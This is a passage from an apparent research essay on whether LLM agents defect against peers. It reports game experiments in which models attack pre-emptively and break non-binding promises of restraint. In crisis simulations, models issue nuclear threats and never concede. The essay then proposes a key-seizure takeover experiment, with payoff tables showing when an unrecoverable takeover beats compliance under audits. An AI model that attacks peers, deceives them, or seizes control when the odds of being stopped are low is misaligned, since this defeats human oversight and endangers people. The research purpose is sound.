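| Three agents | 65 (81%) | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, known to last 10 periods | 80 (100%) | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 34 (43%) | 27 | 7 |

In the first version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before either agent had done anything threatening. Some agents attacked as a precaution against being struck first. GPT-5, for example, reasoned that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Adding a third agent made attacks more common, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about having more peers to worry about.

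Messages seem to have helped a good deal, mainly by preventing attacks by both sides at once. But attacks by one agent on a waiting peer barely changed, occurring in 25 games without messages and 27 with them. These cases matter most when a defection is unrecoverable, because the victim lost without attacking. The messages weren't binding, so an agent could promise restraint and attack anyway.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Across all four versions, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the first version or when it could exchange messages, but attacked in every game when it knew how long the game would last.

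In Chupilkin's game, an attack ends the game for the attacker too, so the attacker collects the best payoff only once, whereas an agent that seized the grid would go on collecting it. With Gan's payoffs, an agent that expected peace to continue would attack in Chupilkin's game only if its discount factor were below 0.22, but no amount of patience would deter a takeover that was certain to succeed. The game may therefore understate the temptation to seize the grid.

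Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that the accident rule then escalated. An agent that plans to stop just short of an irreversible act can therefore still cause it by accident.

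When the crisis had no set end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against other models. When there was a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games against them, often by suddenly using nuclear weapons late in the game. In one of the games with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes.

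Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, one of them fond of risk. The sample of 21 games is also small.

### An experiment with a takeover in it

None of these studies tests whether monitoring deters an unrecoverable defection. Chupilkin's agents can't detect an attack in progress or respond to it, and Payne's threaten each other openly instead of watching for a hidden act. In the other experiments, everyone can carry on after a violation.

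A direct test would compare two versions of a game that differ only in whether the other agents can reverse a takeover. Five agents would each hold one set of keys and earn 2.5 points a round for following the rule. Any of them could try to take the other four sets. After each round, there would be a 95 percent chance that the game continued.

The experimenters would set the chance that an audit stops an attempt in time, and tell the agents what it is. An agent that is stopped would earn 1.0 a round from then on, while one that succeeds would earn 3.2 a round. In the recoverable version, the successful agent's peers would take the keys back after ten rounds, and it would earn 1.0 a round after that. In the unrecoverable version, it would keep earning 3.2 a round until the game ended.

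The table shows the average value of an attempt per round, with later rounds weighted by the chance that the game reaches them. Keeping to the rule is worth 2.50.

| Chance of being stopped in time | Recoverable takeover | Unrecoverable takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.88 | 3.20 |
| 20% | 1.71 | 2.76 |
| 40% | 1.53 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.44 |

An agent that cares only about points should never attempt a recoverable takeover, because later punishment is enough to deter it even if no audit would stop the takeover in time. It should attempt an unrecoverable one when the chance of being stopped is 0 or 20 percent, but not when it is 40 or 80 percent. The rows for 0 and 20 percent are therefore the most informative. If agents attempted no takeovers in those rows in either version, something other than fear of punishment would be restraining them. If they attempted takeovers at 80 percent,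 better audits alone would not deter them. The experimenters would need about 93 games in each version to have a good chance of distinguishing an attempt rate of 30 percent from one of 50 percent.

In a second stage, other AI agents would replace the fixed audit. The experimenters would then measure the chance of a timely response instead of setting it, and could see where the response failed. The peers might miss the theft, leave the response to each other, protect a neighbor that had always been helpful, or strike an innocent one after a false alarm. Some games should include a planted thief that tries to steal whatever its odds, because the number of attempts alone doesn't show how many would succeed. In other games, the experimenters should compare five copies of one model with five different models.

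The opportunity to steal the keys should also come as a surprise. If the keys became vulnerable only after a long run of peaceful rounds, the experiment would show whether an agent's good record predicts what it does when it needs to succeed only once. Offering another opportunity after a failed attempt would show whether the other agents copy the thief, as agents copied rejected cheats in Vaid's experiments.

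Agents that see points and rounds will know they are in a game, and may behave differently when they believe the stakes are real. The experimenters could run a third stage in which the agents manage what looks like an ordinary computer system and come across the keys while working, much as the models in the shutdown experiments came across their history with a peer. The experimenters would lose some control over the payoffs, because nobody would have told the agents what a takeover was worth. The keys would have to work only inside the simulation.
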